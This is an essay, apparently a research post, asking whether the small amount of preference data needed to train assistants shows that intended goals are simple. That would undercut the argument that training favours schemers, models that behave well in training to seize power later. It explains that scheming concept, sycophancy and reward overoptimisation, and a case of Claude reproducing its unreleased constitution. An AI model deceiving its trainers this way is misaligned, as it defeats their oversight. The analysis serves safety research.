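# What the data efficiency of preference learning shows about the information content of intended goals

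## The argument and the terms it uses

Preference learning is the part of a language model's training in which developers shape its behaviour by showing it which responses people prefer. It needs little data by the standards of the field. A model that has learned from a large part of the public internet becomes a useful assistant after training on a modest number of human judgements or against a short written statement of principles. Some researchers infer that the goals developers intend for such models must be simple, meaning that a small amount of information is enough to specify them. If they are right, one argument for expecting AI systems to deceive the people who train them rests on a false premise.

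### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network (essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters) learns to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. Predicting well requires knowledge of what the text is about, so the network learns facts, skills and concepts, including concepts of human conduct such as honesty and cruelty. This knowledge is called its world model. After pretraining, the network will continue almost any text in almost any voice, but it does not consistently answer questions well.

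Post-training is the much shorter stage that gives it such habits. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People look at two responses to the same request and pick the better one; each such judgement is a comparison. A second network, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to give any response a single score. The usual bridge between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a textbook on the method, sets it out. If the two responses have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, then

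P(a person prefers response 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to choose either response, and a two-point lead means that they choose the higher-scoring response about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the formula fits the choices people made. Each response's single score reflects its helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, but also the annotator's culture and the interface in which the comparison took place. Finally, the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

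Constitution-based training replaces many of the human comparisons with a language model's judgments. Developers write a document, the constitution, that describes how the model should behave, and a language model decides which of two responses fits it better. Developers may also have the assistant criticise and rewrite its own drafts to fit the constitution, then train it on the improved versions. With either method, developers want a model that pursues some intended goal, such as being helpful, honest and harmless.

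### Schemers

A high score in training does not reveal why a model earned it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word "schemer" for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. A model that flatters its users because flattery scores well may be pretending to be better than it is, and a model that understands the training process may chase high scores for their own sake, but neither is a schemer unless it performs well as a step towards power. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at roughly 25 per cent if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model, somewhat better than human and aware of its own situation, on varied, long real-world tasks.

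In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) relays an analogy from Ajeya Cotra. A child inherits a large business and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates truly want to help (saints), some want to please the child and make the figures look good (sycophants), and some want control of the business for their own purposes and will behave impeccably until they have it (schemers). The child can only watch how the candidates behave, and saints and schemers look the same on that evidence.

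Training is in the same position as the child. When two models behave identically on everything the training process checks, the result depends on the process's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger illustrates this with a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. The network could sort by colour or by form, since both rules fit the training data. Swapping the colours after training shows that every time, the network learned to sort by colour.

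### The simplicity argument

One candidate for such a bias is a preference for simple solutions. The simplicity argument starts from that preference and ends with the prediction that training favours schemers. Hubinger's talk contains the standard version, which comes to this:

1. Among models that score equally well in training, the process favours those with a shorter description length, that is, those that a shorter program could reproduce.
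2. All models that score well on demanding tasks need much the same world model and the same machinery for planning, so their description lengths differ mainly in the part that specifies the goal.
3. The intended goal is complex: it takes many bits to specify. (This is the complexity premise, and it is the one that evidence about data efficiency threatens.)
4. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well in training, provided that the model expects to gain power by doing so. A schemer's goal can therefore be about as simple as a long-term goal gets.
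5. So the simplest schemers have a shorter description length than the simplest models that pursue the intended goal, and training favours schemers.

How much a bias towards simplicity favours schemers depends on the strength of the bias. A simplicity prior is a weighting of possible models in which each extra bit of description length halves the weight. Under this prior, if the intended goal takes *k* more bits than the schemer's goal, the odds are 2^*k* to 1 in the schemer's favour. Ten extra bits make the odds about a thousand to one, and twenty make them about a million to one. Because the odds change so quickly with each bit, it makes sense to ask how many bits the intended goal takes.

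People have questioned the other premises too. Hubinger offers the argument only for a world in which training runs converge on the same solution regardless of route, and he grants that schemers do worse on speed because they have to work out afresh what behaviour training rewards. Carlsmith doubts that planning machinery takes up the same number of parameters in every model, since a schemer must also reason about when to play along and when to defect, which could require more of them. He also complains that "simplicity" covers different things. It can mean the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in ordinary code, which is roughly Hubinger's meaning, or the number of parameters the network uses for that algorithm. Carlsmith prefers to count parameters because training certainly has to use them sparingly.

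Hubinger makes the complexity premise an explicit condition, arguing that simplicity favors schemers at least where the training objective is relatively complex. Carlsmith's impression is that people who debate scheming often take this complexity for granted because they have in mind the idea that human values are complicated. Some intended goals are simple, such as that of a game-playing agent that should collect gold coins. But developers of assistants want models that follow instructions helpfully, honestly and harmlessly, and for that goal the premise is intuitively quite plausible.

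### Where the complexity premise comes from

Much of the argument's appeal comes from a 2007 thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies. The owner wants to get an elderly mother out of a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so the owner asks it to increase the distance between the mother and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added restriction leaves some other terrible way to meet the request, and Yudkowsky concluded that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality. He wrote that a finite message could describe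 all the judgements a person would make, but that it would not necessarily be small.

In *Complexity of value*, a reference article last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky made this into a thesis that value consists of a large number of independent facts that no simple rule generates. He cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, which includes health, knowledge, friendship, beauty, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. He argues that attempts to reduce the list to one simple principle fail, as Bentham's attempt to reduce everything to pleasure did. He also argues that value is fragile. If an exact specification of worthwhile happiness took a thousand bytes, an AI that had only 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it. The thousand bytes (8,000 bits) are an illustration, and Yudkowsky does not estimate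 the real length.

The thesis applies only to an AI whose builders must finish specifying its preferences in advance, "without further looking at humans", so that later human advice cannot fill the gaps. Yudkowsky concludes that builders cannot write such preferences by hand and need some way for the AI to learn them. He also excludes descriptions that are short only because they require absurd amounts of computation. For example, a tiny program that re-ran evolutionary histories until something like humanity appeared might specify human values in very few bits, but nobody could or should run it.

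Language models have since led people to argue about what the thesis implied in the first place. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, took it to show little more than that an AI has to learn human values because they can't be coded by hand. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could tell good outcomes from bad ones in text nearly as well as an ordinary person, and Barnett counted this as evidence that specifying values is easier than writers at MIRI had suggested. He did not argue that GPT-4 cares about those values. In a preface from May 2024, Yudkowsky protested that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding what people value, and that the complexity concerns what one has to get it to *want*.

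The complexity premise is a claim about goals that someone must write out in full, applied to goals that a network learns from data on top of what it already knows. Judging whether the claim still holds for learned goals requires care about what a bit is.

### Two meanings of "bit"

In the theory of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, bits measure how far a message narrows the possibilities. Selecting one message from *N* equally likely ones conveys log₂ *N* bits, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains, so an answer that singles out one suspect among eight conveys three bits. When some messages are likelier than others, the average falls. It is then the entropy of the source,

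H = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*),

where *p* is the probability of each message and the sum runs over all of them. A yes-or-no question with evenly balanced odds yields one bit per answer. If the answer is "yes" nine times out of ten, each answer yields on average only 0.47 bits, because the listener could mostly have guessed it.

The description length of an object depends only on that object, not on what else might have been sent in its place. Its technical name is Kolmogorov complexity, usually written *K*(*x*). *Meaningful Information* defines it as the length of a shortest binary program that computes the object *x* on a fixed reference computer. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a tiny description length, since one line of code prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a description length of about a million bits, because few strings have programs much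 shorter than themselves. Fewer than 2^(*n*−10) programs are more than ten bits shorter than *n* bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of length *n* can have a program that short.

No general procedure computes description length. In practice, one can only establish an upper bound, by producing a program of that length. Description length also depends on the choice of reference computer or programming language, but switching between them changes it by no more than a fixed constant, which theorists usually disregard. Carlsmith is not sure that one can disregard the constant when comparing the goals of AI systems, and his worry is fair if a difference of twenty bits corresponds to odds of a million to one.

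Shannon information and description length can differ by any amount. A source with only two possible messages conveys at most one bit of Shannon information, as *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) points out, yet the description length of each message can be arbitrarily large. Suppose two people agree that one lamp in a window stands for the full text of a certain encyclopaedia and two lamps for the full text of another. The lamps convey one bit, but either encyclopaedia would take hundreds of millions of bits to describe. Averaged over everything a source emits, description length typically matches entropy, a correspondence that *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026) restates. But the match holds only up to the length of a description of the source itself, which for the lamps includes both encyclopaedias.

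Conditional description length accounts for what the receiver already has. *K*(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when it may also read *y*. For example, someone who owns a library of a million volumes needs only a shelf number to find a particular novel in it. A shelf number takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, so the novel's conditional description length, given the library, is 20 bits or less. Someone with no library and no knowledge of the book needs the text itself, so the description length of a 100,000-word novel is something like a million bits, even after good compression.

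The two lengths constrain each other in one direction only. Apart from a small constant,

*K*(*x*) ≤ *K*(*y*) + *K*(*x* | *y*),

since one can always describe the library first and then give the shelf number. A short shelf number therefore puts a low ceiling on the length of the novel only if the library is small. In the debate about schemers, *y* is typically a pretrained model and *x* the intended goal. Yudkowsky's thesis is about *K*(*x*), and a large *K*(*x*) is compatible with a *K*(*x* | *y*) of almost any size up to *K*(*x*) itself.

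### The data-efficiency argument and the pointer reply

The case against the complexity premise has three steps:

1. A small amount of preference data was enough to turn pretrained models into assistants that behave as their developers intend.
2. So the developers supplied only a small number of bits about the intended goal.
3. So the intended goal is simple.

The second step uses "information" in Shannon's sense, since data cannot narrow the possibilities by more bits than they contain. The third step switches from Shannon information to description length, and there is a reasonable defense of this switch. Training is a mechanical procedure that takes the data and returns a model with the intended goal, so the procedure and the data together form a program for producing that goal. The goal's description length can therefore exceed the size of the data by at most the length of the procedure's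 description.

The argument has several forms. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, reasons from how small and easy to train reward models are, and calls values "relatively computationally simple". The post *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* uses Abbeel and Ng's bound for learning a goal from expert demonstrations to estimate how much data a learner would need. The estimate is at least 20 billion samples if human values vary along a great many independent dimensions, and about 200 times fewer if they vary along only a few. The post offers low dimensionality as a possible reason why constitution-based training works better than people expected, though its author claims confidence only in the direction of the result, not in the numbers. Low dimensionality also doesn't guarantee a short description, because each dimension may take many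 bits to describe. Both versions infer that the target is simple because it is easy to learn. If that inference holds, the complexity premise is false for the goals that developers now aim at, and a schemer's goal can't be much simpler than those goals.

The pointer reply is that the developers did supply few bits, but that those bits don't measure the goal's information content. Before post-training starts, the model's world model already contains concepts such as honesty and helpfulness. The data therefore have to supply only a pointer, a short instruction that picks out one of these concepts without describing it, just as a shelf number identifies a novel in a library without reproducing its text.

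## How many bits human comparisons supply

The data-efficiency argument and the pointer reply both start from the premise that human comparisons supply few bits. Papers on preference learning report how many labels they used, but that count is only an upper bound on the bits of information the labels supply about the intended goal. It can be several times too high, and it leaves out information that reached the model by other routes.

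### What one comparison conveys

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so its label conveys at most one bit on average. It conveys the full bit only if the learner had no idea which response people would prefer and the person choosing never errs. Suppose instead that people pick the better response with probability *q*. The label then conveys on average at most

1 − H(*q*),

where H(*q*) is the entropy of two outcomes with probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*. It is the share of each bit that goes to waste on noise. With *q* = 1 nothing goes to waste. With *q* = 0.5 the labels are coin tosses and convey nothing.

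In the Bradley–Terry formula, *q* depends on the gap between the two responses' scores. When the gap is one point, people choose the better response 73 per cent of the time, and the label conveys at most 0.16 bits about which response is better. A gap of two points raises the limit to 0.47 bits, and a gap of four points raises it to 0.87. A label comparing two responses of nearly equal quality is therefore mostly noise.

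Without an answer key, *q* can't be measured directly, but agreement between labellers gives an estimate. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that the labellers for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts and found 73 per cent agreement in their main evaluation. If two labellers err independently and equally often, the probability that they agree, because both are right or both are wrong, is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Setting this to 0.73 gives *q* ≈ 0.84, and so about 0.36 bits per label.

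That figure assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. If their difficulty varies, labels can carry more information at the same agreement rate. In the extreme case, 46 per cent of comparisons are so clear that everyone agrees, and labellers choose at random on the rest. They would still agree 73 per cent of the time overall, but the average label would convey 0.46 bits.

When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority verdict of three labellers on the same comparison, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 per cent. If the comparisons had been equally hard and the labellers' errors independent, it would have risen to 78 per cent. If the comparisons had been a mix of obvious cases and coin tosses, the majority verdict would have done no better than a single label. The lower estimate of bits per comparison is therefore probably closer to the truth, at least for summaries.

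Agreement rates cannot detect mistakes that labellers share. If the same confident falsehood fools every labeller, they all agree, and the label conveys less about the intended goal than the calculation implies. Comparing labellers' choices with the developers' own judgement is more informative. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early Anthropic assistant, reports that crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63 per cent of the time. If the researchers always judge correctly, *q* is 0.63 and a label conveys only 0.05 bits. If they err as often as the crowdworkers do, it conveys about 0.20 bits, or up to 0.26 if difficulty varies. However, the check covered only about 320 comparisons, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor.

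### Rankings and pairs

InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of *K* responses conveys at most log₂(*K*!) bits, because there are *K*! possible orders. This limit is 4.6 bits for four responses and 18.5 bits for nine, which have 9! = 362,880 possible orders. The limits are lower than the number of pairs each ranking settles, six and 36 respectively, because the order of some pairs follows from the order of others. For example, a labeller who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C.

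Ouyang and colleagues encountered this redundancy when training their reward model. When they shuffled all the pairs together as if each were a separate piece of evidence, the model overfitted after a single pass through the data, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one ranking together prevented the overfitting.

The training set contained rankings for 33,207 prompts. The upper limit on their total information is between 152,000 and 613,000 bits, depending on how many responses each ranking contained. Counting each pair of responses as one bit would have given between 199,000 and 1.2 million bits.

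### Information about the goal and the length of the label list

Labelling errors reduce what the labels convey about the intended goal, but they do not make the list of labels any shorter, and the length of that list matters in its own right. The data-efficiency argument already treats the training procedure and the data as a program for the goal. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, apply the same idea to a pretrained model: anyone who has the same starting model, code and inputs needs only the labels to rebuild the trained model exactly. With comparisons, the inputs are the prompts and the responses, and each label takes one bit. So

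*K*(trained model | starting model, code, prompts, responses) ≤ number of labels + a small constant.

The list has to include the mistaken labels, because they also shaped the model. Compression would not shorten it much. InstructGPT's reward models were 72.4 per cent accurate at predicting the choices of the labellers who had trained them, and a code that uses predictions this accurate still needs about 0.85 bits per choice.

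Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, so about 65,000 bits are enough to reproduce their model given everything else used in training. That is eight kilobytes, or a 1,300-word article in plain text. The same comparisons convey perhaps 22,000 to 29,000 bits about what the labellers preferred. This smaller number doesn't belong in the simplicity argument because it measures Shannon information, which puts no limit on description length. The length of the label list limits only the conditional description length, which takes everything else used in training as given. For InstructGPT, that includes GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters fill about 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each.

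One early experiment comes close to removing this condition. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. Their networks started from random parameters, which a few lines of code and a random seed can reproduce, so there was no pretrained world model that could have held the goal in advance. The clips came from the training run itself, so the simulator and training code could regenerate them too, and only the labels would have to be supplied separately.

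The experiment therefore shows that some goals have short descriptions. This is unsurprising for the standard robot tasks, whose rewards were simple formulas in distances, positions and velocities. But a one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, and Christiano and colleagues considered it unclear how to write a reward for backflips by hand. People could prefer either clip or mark the two as equally good, so each answer conveyed at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and all 900 conveyed at most about 1,400. A goal can be hard to code by hand and still have a short description, so the difficulty of coding a goal is weaker evidence that it takes many bits to specify. However, a backflip is a very different goal from honesty, and the physics simulator supplies much of its definition.

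### The main studies in bits

The table summarises the human judgements in four studies. The ceiling, in bits, is also the length of the label list. Where a study reported an agreement rate, the last figure in its row allows for labelling errors, using the methods above. The InstructGPT figure relies on a rough guess that errors reduce the information in a ranking by the same proportion as in a single label.

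| Study | Human judgements | Ceiling in bits | Result | Bits about the goal, allowing for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | 700 per task | 1,100 | Nearly matched training on the true reward | – |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari games | 5,500 per game | 8,700 | Substantial learning in most of seven games | – |
| Christiano and colleagues, backflip | 900 | 1,400 | Consistent backflips | – |
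| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 64,832 | 65,000 | People preferred a small model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time | 22,000–29,000 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | 33,207 rankings | 152,000–613,000 | Labellers preferred it to GPT-3 85% of the time | 55,000–280,000 |
| Bai and colleagues, Anthropic's assistant | about 162,000 | 162,000 | Crowdworkers preferred it to professional writers about 57% of the time | 8,000–42,000 |

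Christiano and colleagues gave no agreement rate, but they assumed in their reward model that people answer at random a tenth of the time. On a two-way choice, this caps *q* at 0.95 and the label at 0.71 bits. They also compared human labels with error-free artificial ones. On most Atari games, a set of human labels often did about as well as a set of artificial labels 40 per cent smaller. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as artificial ones to equally efficient, except on one task where they did better because the people labelling favoured behaviour that kept the robot upright.

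Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons come from three batches. The first contained 44,000 about helpfulness and 42,000 about harmfulness, the second contained 52,000 about helpfulness and 2,000 about harmfulness, and the third contained 22,000 about helpfulness. People recorded how strongly they preferred a response, which could have conveyed more than one bit per comparison, but Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary choices.

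These totals don't show how few labels would have been enough. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, so the last 56,000 labels added roughly three points. Perhaps the first few thousand bits already contained most of the information the labels could provide about what makes a good summary, or perhaps the training method wasted most of the later bits.

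Success in these studies also means only that people preferred the outputs, which is narrower than learning a goal. Stiennon and colleagues found that when they optimised a model heavily for its reward-model score, the summaries got worse, until the scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The labels were enough to train a good summariser, but they didn't specify what makes a summary good precisely enough to withstand that much optimisation.

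### What the label counts leave out

Before using InstructGPT's reward model, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on demonstrations, which are example responses that people wrote, for 12,725 training prompts. The demonstrations averaged 38 tokens (words or parts of words) for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts, or about 555,000 tokens in total. Even at one bit per token, which is probably too low, they contain nearly as many bits as the highest estimate for the rankings. Some of this is repetition, because Ouyang and colleagues built several training examples from the same instruction, and much of the rest concerns the subject of the request rather than how an assistant should behave. Still, counting only the comparisons leaves out a similar amount of human data.

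Bai and colleagues used no demonstrations of this kind, but they too started from more than a plain text predictor. Before using the crowdworkers' labels, they trained their model to imitate its own behaviour under a prompt that described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and they gave the reward model a preliminary round of preference training.

Another omission is the instructions that developers give to labellers. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes pages of guidance for InstructGPT's labellers on ranking responses as helpful, truthful and harmless, and calls it "the spec that actually shapes the labels". Stiennon and colleagues asked their labellers to weigh six qualities of a summary, from faithfulness to the post down to matching its style, and told them that they would learn the trade-offs through practice and feedback. The labellers also had a shared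 chat room and received regular corrections. This guidance doesn't add to the bits that reached the model, since it could affect the model only through the labels, but it is relevant to how much the developers themselves had to specify. Bai and colleagues specified rather little. They mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so much of the content of those labels came from ideas that the crowdworkers already had.

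The choice of prompts has the most influence on what the labels can be about. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that such choices determine which distinctions a reward model can learn. InstructGPT's ranked prompts averaged 199 tokens, 6.6 million tokens in all, and the bound on the trained model's description length treats every one of them as given. Of the annotated training prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, about 1.1 per cent asked for a moral judgement and 0.4 per cent contained an explicit safety constraint. If those shares hold for the whole set, the rankings on prompts that asked for moral judgements supply fewer than 7,000 bits. Ouyang and colleagues also told labellers to put helpfulness first during training when it conflicted with other aims. Most of InstructGPT's bits concern what makes a useful piece of writing, so treating them all as a measurement of "helpful,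 honest and harmless" would be misleading.

Christiano and colleagues guarded against a leak of this kind. In many standard tasks the episode ends when the robot falls over or the player dies, so the timing reveals part of the goal. They removed these endings so that human feedback would be the only guidance. They also showed that it matters which clips people compare. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

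The count omits the information developers add when they try many settings and keep the run that works best. This omission is negligible, because picking one run out of a thousand adds only ten bits.

### Can one label remove many bits of uncertainty?

All these ceilings depend on a binary label conveying at most one bit on average. Donoway and colleagues call it a common confusion to think that a single binary label can provide at most one bit, and say it can provide more when it settles which rule governs the data. If that were true on average, every ceiling in the table would be too low.

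Donoway and colleagues give the example of a learner with *m* equally likely hypotheses, only one of which fits the first labelled example. The learner's uncertainty falls from log₂ *m* bits to zero, which for a thousand hypotheses is about ten bits, although the label was only a yes or a no. The formal version assumes that exactly one hypothesis predicts the observed label and that the same number of hypotheses predict each possible label. Together, these conditions imply that each label has exactly one hypothesis, so there are as many hypotheses as labels. With a yes-or-no label there are therefore only two hypotheses, and choosing between them takes one bit.

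A label can remove ten bits of uncertainty when the question doesn't divide the hypotheses evenly. Suppose one hypothesis out of 1,024 predicts "yes" and the other 1,023 predict "no". A "yes" leaves only one hypothesis and conveys ten bits, but the learner should expect it only once in 1,024 times. A "no" eliminates one hypothesis and conveys about 0.0014 bits. The average is 0.011 bits, far less than the one bit from a question that splits the hypotheses in half.

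A list of *n* two-way labels is also unlikely to convey much more than *n* bits. Only 2^*n* such lists are possible, so under the learner's own probabilities, the chance that a list conveys more than *n* + *c* bits is below 2^−*c*. The chance of exceeding *n* bits by more than 20 is therefore less than one in a million. A learner whose expectations are badly wrong can see such lists more often, but each list is still only *n* bits long, so the limit on the trained model's description length still holds.

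Donoway and colleagues' argument is stronger for written answers. Their example is the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. An example answer shows which sort of response is wanted, and it can convey many bits because there are so many possible answers. This is another reason to count InstructGPT's demonstrations separately from its comparisons. Developers who know the intended goal can also convey information by choosing a revealing prompt, but those extra bits are in the prompt, not the label.

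### An estimate from the number of features

*value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* bases its estimate of 20 billion samples on a theorem from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Abbeel and Ng assume that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of *k* known features. For a driver, these might include speed, distance from other cars and time spent on the verge. The learner measures how much of each feature the expert accumulates on average, then looks for behaviour that accumulates about the same amounts. If the amounts match, the learner earns about the same reward as the expert, whatever the weights are.

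The number of demonstrations depends on how accurately the learner has to measure *k* averages. It is enough to have

*m* ≥ 2*k* / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2*k*/δ),

where ε is the shortfall in reward that one will tolerate, δ is the chance of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the reward counts (0.9 means about ten steps, 0.99 about a hundred). The post compares *k* = 10, for simple values, with *k* = 1,000, for complex ones. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations for ten features and 21 billion for a thousand. The ratio is close to 180, in line with the post's factor of about 200. A shorter horizon of ten steps divides both numbers by a hundred.

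The post takes the formula to give the number of demonstrations a learner needs. The theorem shows only that this many are enough, so it doesn't rule out learning complex values from fewer. It also guarantees only that the learner behaves well, not that it recovers the expert's reward.

The larger problem for the complexity premise is that the estimate takes the features as given and counts only the bits needed to weight them. Suppose each weight takes ten bits. A thousand weights then take 10,000 bits, far fewer than a requirement of 21 billion demonstrations would suggest. But if one of the features is "honesty", the estimate includes ten bits for how much honesty matters and none for what honesty is. Whether *k* is ten or a thousand, the estimate leaves out the definitions of the features, the part of the goal that people who believe in the complexity of value have always thought takes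 a long description.

### Fewer human labels, and labels from machines

The table describes work from 2017 to 2022, and the ceilings have since come down. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 comparisons and did as well as standard training with 200,000. Standard training here collects all the comparisons first, then fits the reward model, then trains the assistant. The new method updates both models after every 64 comparisons, so that people judge the responses the assistant currently writes. A small addition to each training signal prevents the collapse in performance seen in earlier methods of this kind.

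The rest of the gain comes from choosing more informative comparisons. For each prompt the assistant writes sixteen responses, and a hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which response in a pair people would choose. People then label the pair on which the predictions vary most. In one example, the prompt asks for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because the choice between them would be random whatever the goal is. The most useful pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", because the choice depends on what people want. Each label takes up one bit in the list, but only the second gives much information about the goal.

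*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label is most sensitive to small changes in the score gap when the gap is close to zero, so near-ties are good questions for a learner that already knows the scores roughly and needs to know them precisely. But a near-tie is useless if every hypothesis predicts the same tie, as with the two ways of writing "positive".

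Asghari and colleagues used a reward model instead of people to make the choices in the experiment and to judge the results. The reward model was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They predict that a million labels under their method would match a billion under standard training, but they extrapolate this thousandfold gain from curves that stop at 200,000 labels.

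Even the tenfold gain shows that a label count depends heavily on the method used. The ceiling fell from 200,000 bits to below 20,000 while the goal, the starting model, the source of the labels and the measure of success stayed the same. The older figure mostly reflected an inefficient method, and the newer one may too, since Asghari and colleagues expect further improvements. A large label count therefore doesn't show that the intended goal takes many bits to specify, given a pretrained model.

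Other recent methods let machines supply some of the labels. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Haytham M. (2026) send a comparison to the costly outside judge only when a group of reward models disagree about it. Where the reward models are already reliable, they provide the label themselves. These labels can help the assistant learn, but they add no bits to those the outside judge supplied, because the training code can compute them from the labels it already has.

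The same reasoning applies where a program can check the answer. Lambert notes that in mathematics, developers can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and label the pair automatically. To teach a model to obey formatting requests, they can sample one response with the instruction "respond in all lowercase" and another without it, then prefer the one that complies. A million such labels contain no more information about the goal than the checking program and its inputs.

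Developers also increasingly use language models as judges. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a shift from fixed sets of human choices towards judgements that strong language models produce or explain, which lowers the cost of collecting human preferences. The number of comparisons labelled this way doesn't indicate how much information humans supplied. Given the judging model, the code and the prompts, describing all the labels takes barely more bits than describing the instructions the developers wrote for the judge.

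## How much a written constitution specifies

Human comparisons convey the intended goal one choice at a time. With a constitution, developers describe the goal in ordinary language and leave most of the choosing to a language model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used lists of sixteen short principles in *Constitutional AI*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the method. They remarked in a footnote that the principles involve "such a small number of bits of information" that those bits deserve careful study.

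### From text to training signal

In the first of the method's two stages, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. For example, when asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. The training code then adds a written instruction to identify how the last reply was harmful, and the assistant writes a critique. After a second instruction to remove the harmful content, the assistant rewrites its reply and advises against the break-in. This cycle runs four times per prompt, each time with a critique instruction and a matching rewrite instruction picked at random from sixteen pairs. A pretrained model then learns to imitate the rewritten replies.

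In the second stage, this new model writes two responses to each prompt. A language model called the feedback model receives both responses and one of sixteen principles for comparing them. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". A reward model is then trained on the probabilities the feedback model assigns to the two choices. The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary RLHF.

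The text affects the assistant only through critiques, rewrites and judgements. As with other machine-made labels, the training code can regenerate all of these, so the limit on the trained model's description length becomes

*K*(trained model | starting models, code, prompts) ≤ length of the text + number of human labels + a small constant.

The feedback model produced 182,831 comparisons in the 2022 experiment, and none of them appears on the right-hand side.

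### Counting the bits in a text

As a rough rule, English text carries about one bit of information per character. In 1951 Shannon had people guess the next letter of English passages and estimated from their success that each letter carries only 0.6 to 1.3 bits, because the preceding text makes it largely predictable.

A language model gives a more exact count, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The code length of a text is

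*L* = Σ log₂(1/*p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A standard technique called arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a file at most a couple of bits longer than *L*, so *L* is an upper limit on the text's conditional description length, given the language model.

The sixteen comparison principles of 2022 contain about 2,300 characters, or about 2,300 bits at one bit per character. Compressing them with a language model would take fewer bits, because they repeatedly describe the preferred response as less harmful, more ethical or more polite. The critique and rewrite instructions add roughly 5,000 characters. Together the lists take about 7,000 bits, less than a kilobyte, not counting a few worked examples given to the models.

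Anthropic's current constitution is much longer. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts the document, released in January 2026, at over 35,000 tokens. At about four characters per token and one bit per character, that is about 140,000 bits. Large language models can compress ordinary prose to something like two to three bits per token, which would lower the estimate to between 70,000 and 105,000 bits. Even 70,000 bits is thirty times the length of the 2022 comparison principles. The 140,000-bit estimate is close to the 162,000 bits in the label list of Anthropic's first assistant, so a constitution is no longer necessarily a much smaller specification than a set of comparisons.

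The code length also depends on the language model's training data. Willison recounts that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce the constitution before it was published, which the model could do because Anthropic had used the document in training. The code length of a text is close to zero for a model that can reproduce it, so a fair count has to use a model that was not trained on the constitution.

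### What the first constitution replaced

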